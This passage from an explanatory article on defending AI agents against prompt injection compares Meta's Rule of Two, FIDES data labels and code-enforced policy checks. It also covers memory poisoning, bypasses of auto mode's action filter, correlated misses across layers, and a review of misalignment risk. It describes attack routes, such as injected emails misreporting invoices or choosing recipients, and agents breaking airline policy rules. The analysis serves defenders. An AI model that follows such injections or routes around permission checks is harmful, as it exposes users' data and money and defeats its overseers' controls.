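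An email assistant normally has all three properties, and Meta suggests several ways to remove one. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients unless a person has approved the draft. If a task needs all three in one session, Meta calls for supervision by a person or some other reliable check. An agent can also change its configuration partway through. For example, it could browse the web first and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal documents.

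The Rule of Two is far easier to apply than FIDES, since a developer can work it out from a list of the agent's tools. It is also cruder, because it restricts the whole session rather than particular pieces of data. An assistant limited to trusted senders would miss an invoice from a new supplier, and if every draft needed approval, the user would soon click "approve" out of habit. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026), which describes a nearly identical rule, adds that attackers often find ways to manipulate input that developers considered trustworthy. A friend's hijacked email account would be an example.

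Meta gives no measurements of how well the rule works. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes or misinformation in the agent's answers.

### Symbolic guardrails

Hong and colleagues studied more ordinary checks, which they call symbolic guardrails because code enforces them without a model's judgement. Most compare a request with a database before running it. For example, an airline's software can confirm that a ticket belongs to a passenger before cancelling it. Other checks force the agent to use a fixed format, require the user's confirmation, or replace the agent's words with a standard message.

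The team analysed safety policies for three benchmarks, which covered an airline's customer service, a car's voice assistant and a medical records system. The first two came with written policies, and the team had language models generate one for the third. After setting aside sentences that weren't requirements, they judged that code could enforce 93 of the remaining 126 requirements (74%). Simple checks were enough for 88 of those, and the other five needed something like FIDES's data tracking or rules about the order of actions.

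The checks didn't lower the task completion rate. With GPT-5, completion rose from 59% to 72% for the car assistant and from 59% to 67% for medical records. On the airline tasks, it rose from 68% to 70% with GPT-5 and from 36% to 48% with GPT-4o, though these increases could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that when a check blocks an agent, the agent reads the error message and tries something better instead of finishing with the wrong result.

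This result looks much better than FIDES's, but the two systems block different things. The airline's rules forbid actions that violate its policy, so blocking them rarely prevents a correct result. FIDES blocks many actions that would have been correct because it can't show that an attacker had no influence on them. A company should probably start with policy checks like the airline's and add data tracking where an injected instruction could do serious damage.

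The software rejected every request that broke an enforceable rule, so by definition none was broken with the guardrails on. The rules also need reliable inputs. To check who owned a ticket, Hong and colleagues added a parameter for the passenger's ID, which the model supplies. An attacker who misled the model might get it to supply the real owner's ID, unless another check tied the ID to the logged-in user. The software should take such facts from the login system whenever it can.

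### Guarantees that survive a failing model

If an injection misleads the email assistant, the mail program still rejects forbidden addresses, and FIDES still prevents untrusted text from determining the recipient. The attacker can still influence anything the rules leave open, such as the wording of a summary or the choice of one email from four. Human approval still offers partial protection. The software holds the message until someone answers, but the misled model may have written the explanation that the person reads. The approval screen should therefore show the actual recipient and attachment, taken directly from the tool call.

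Labels can protect against false memories only if they last as long as the notes they're attached to. FIDES labels anything a tool writes by combining the labels of the request and of all the data the tool read. If a developer applied this to an agent's memory, a stranger's claim about the accountant's new address would still be labeled untrusted when the agent retrieved it months later, and the software would refuse to use that address as a recipient. This follows from the design, but the AgentDojo tests didn't cover attacks that persist across sessions.

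Labels would also accumulate in memory. A summary of a hundred emails is untrusted if any one of them was, and only people allowed to read all hundred may read it, which may leave only the user. These restrictions make the memory safe but not very useful. The Rule of Two is too permissive across sessions, because it applies to one session at a time. An assistant can read strangers' emails on Monday, save notes, and start on Tuesday with a fresh context and permission to send mail. The notes bring back Monday's untrusted text, so developers should treat persistent memory as untrustworthy input unless they know where each entry came from.

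A summary can't delete a rule that the software enforces, but it can still delete an instruction that nobody has turned into a rule.

The advantage of permissions is clearest when a vendor replaces the model. In the airline tests, GPT-5 broke rules that were only in the prompt much less often than GPT-4o did, but with the checks on, no violation went through with either model. The agent's usefulness still depends on the model, as the travel results for GPT-4o and o1 show.

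Replacing the model can also expose gaps in the rules. Suppose a developer has blocked the tool that deletes files, and the vendor's next version comes with a new tool that moves files to a bin and empties it. The new tool isn't on the developer's list of forbidden tools, so the model can use it. A list of permitted tools would block it until someone added it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this approach in 1975, with access denied unless someone has granted it.

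### Harm that breaks no rule

Enforcing rules outside the model requires someone to write them, and few people have done so for agents. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security and found that 85% stated no checkable requirement. Most gave the agent no safety policy. Others gave only goals, such as refusing "unsafe" requests, without defining "unsafe". None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had checkable rules that applied across tasks.

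Benchmarks may reflect researchers' interests more than companies' needs, but they do show that writing enforceable rules can be difficult. Hong and colleagues lacked the medical knowledge to write checks for ten of the medical rules that code could have enforced, such as the correct dosage units for different drugs. In another benchmark, the expected answers to two almost identical questions about a sales lead contradicted each other, so no single rule fitted both.

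Some rules can't become code without changing their meaning. An airline might tell its agent not to offer compensation unless the passenger explicitly asks. Software could easily block compensation until the passenger's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but this would frustrate a passenger who asked for a refund on a ruined holiday. Hong and colleagues also found no symbolic check for invented facts, tone of voice or common sense.

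Permissions and data rules are harder to write for open-ended tasks. A user who asks the assistant to "sort out my inbox" hasn't said which emails matter, and a rule broad enough to allow the job also allows a lot of damage, such as deleting important emails. The labels in FIDES don't help much, because the request that led to the deletions did come from the user.

Attackers can also achieve a lot without any forbidden action. A false email could lead the assistant to tell its user that an invoice is already paid. The assistant is allowed to write that summary, and the harm occurs when the user doesn't pay. In FIDES, the second model reads the false email and may repeat it. Costa and colleagues say that a developer could also require the assistant's messages to the user to rely on trusted data, but the assistant could then no longer summarise emails from strangers.

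The enforcing code can also contain mistakes. Costa and colleagues point out that the working version of f-secure, an earlier system with a formal proof of security, still let untrusted data influence plans indirectly. FIDES needs a wrapper around each tool to attach the right labels, and an error in one wrapper could mark untrusted text as trusted. Checks may also block one route to a result but miss another, such as the file edits that bypassed auto mode's action filter in Ji and colleagues' tests. A reference monitor has to cover every such route, which is difficult when the agent can write and run its own programs.

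### Two layers that miss the same attacks

Since every layer has gaps, developers combine several. The benefit depends on whether the layers miss the same attacks. If one layer misses a share m₁ of attacks and another misses m₂, the share that gets past both is

m₁m₂ + ρ · √( m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂) )

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each layer misses 10% and the misses are independent, ρ is 0 and 1% of attacks get past both. At a correlation of 0.5, the share is 1% plus half of 9%, or 5.5%. At a correlation of 1, the second layer adds nothing.

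Even 5.5% is too low if the attacker adapts. Suppose that one attack in 19 always gets past both layers, and that each layer independently misses 5% of the others. Each layer then misses 10% overall, and 5.5% of attacks get past both, as in the calculation with a correlation of 0.5. An attacker who discovers which attacks always work will send only those and succeed every time.

In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, human testers were less likely to catch the dangerous commands that auto mode missed. If their misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. They refused only 6, and chance would produce a number that low less than 1% of the time. Those 116 commands were probably harder for people to recognise as dangerous, too.

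Two text detectors are likely to miss more of the same attacks than a detector and a person would. Many of the texts that got past the detectors in Nasr and colleagues' study resembled ordinary office messages, and a second detector would also have to let most such messages through. The study is therefore a reason to expect little from a stack of similar detectors, at least against someone who can test attacks on the whole stack.

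Anthropic combines layers that differ more, by training the model to resist injections and adding probes that inspect tool results. In the September tests with the stronger automated attacker, the probes cut the success rate against Opus 5 by four-fifths, which supports having the second layer. But the attacker still broke every scenario, so a persistent attacker could find attacks that both layers missed.

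A second layer catches more attacks only if it can block an action by itself. Auto mode's action filter blocks an action only when both its quick check and its slower check flag it, which reduces false alarms but lets a larger number of dangerous actions through.

A permission rule should share fewer failures with a trained safeguard than another classifier would, because the wording of an attack doesn't affect it. But attackers can choose a goal that the rules don't block. If the rules prevent the assistant from emailing the inbox to a stranger, an attacker might have it misreport an invoice instead. The permission layer then misses every attempt, and only the model and its filters can stop the attack.

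### What trained safeguards add

It isn't clear how much trained safeguards have contributed to the low rate of serious harm so far. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. That risk comes from models pursuing harmful aims of their own, which is a different danger from injection. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the claim. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agrees as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gives less weight to alignment training and safeguards, and calls Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

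Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says the company's comments changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic has also become less confident, rating the alignment risk of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as "low rather than very low" and citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

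If agents are safe mostly because their capabilities are limited, they will become less safe as models improve unless something else replaces those limits. Permissions are a good candidate because they don't depend on what the model is trying to do. But the code that enforces them can have flaws, and stronger models are better at finding flaws in code. Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity tests Anthropic reported. A permission check that stops today's agents may not stop a much more capable one that is looking for a way around it.

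Trained safeguards are still necessary. Suppose a user tells the email assistant to write to an elderly contact, pretend to be from the bank and ask for a password. The user has permission to send mail, the recipient is in the contact list and nothing untrusted influenced the request, so every rule in FIDES allows it. Stopping this message requires a model or a person to judge its content.

Training also helps prevent actions that are permitted but foolish, such as deleting a draft the user wrote yesterday. Developers could not list all such cases in a permission system in advance.

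A model that resists injection also leaves fewer forbidden actions for the other layers to block. Suppose attackers send a million emails, each meant to trigger a forbidden action, and a bug in the permission check lets one in a thousand of those actions through. A model that follows 30% of the injections would attempt 300,000 forbidden actions, and about 300 would succeed. A model that follows 0.1% would attempt 1,000, and about one would succeed. The advantage would be smaller against an attacker who had found the bug and built every attack around it.

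Fewer attempts also mean fewer approval requests, so people have more reason to read the ones they get. David C recommends logging failed tool calls as well, because attackers usually need several tries and the failures can reveal an attack early. This works best if the model rarely attempts anything forbidden when it isn't under attack. GPT-5 broke enforceable rules in 20% of Hong and colleagues' airline tasks without any prompt injection, and in a system like that, most failed calls would be unrelated to an attack.
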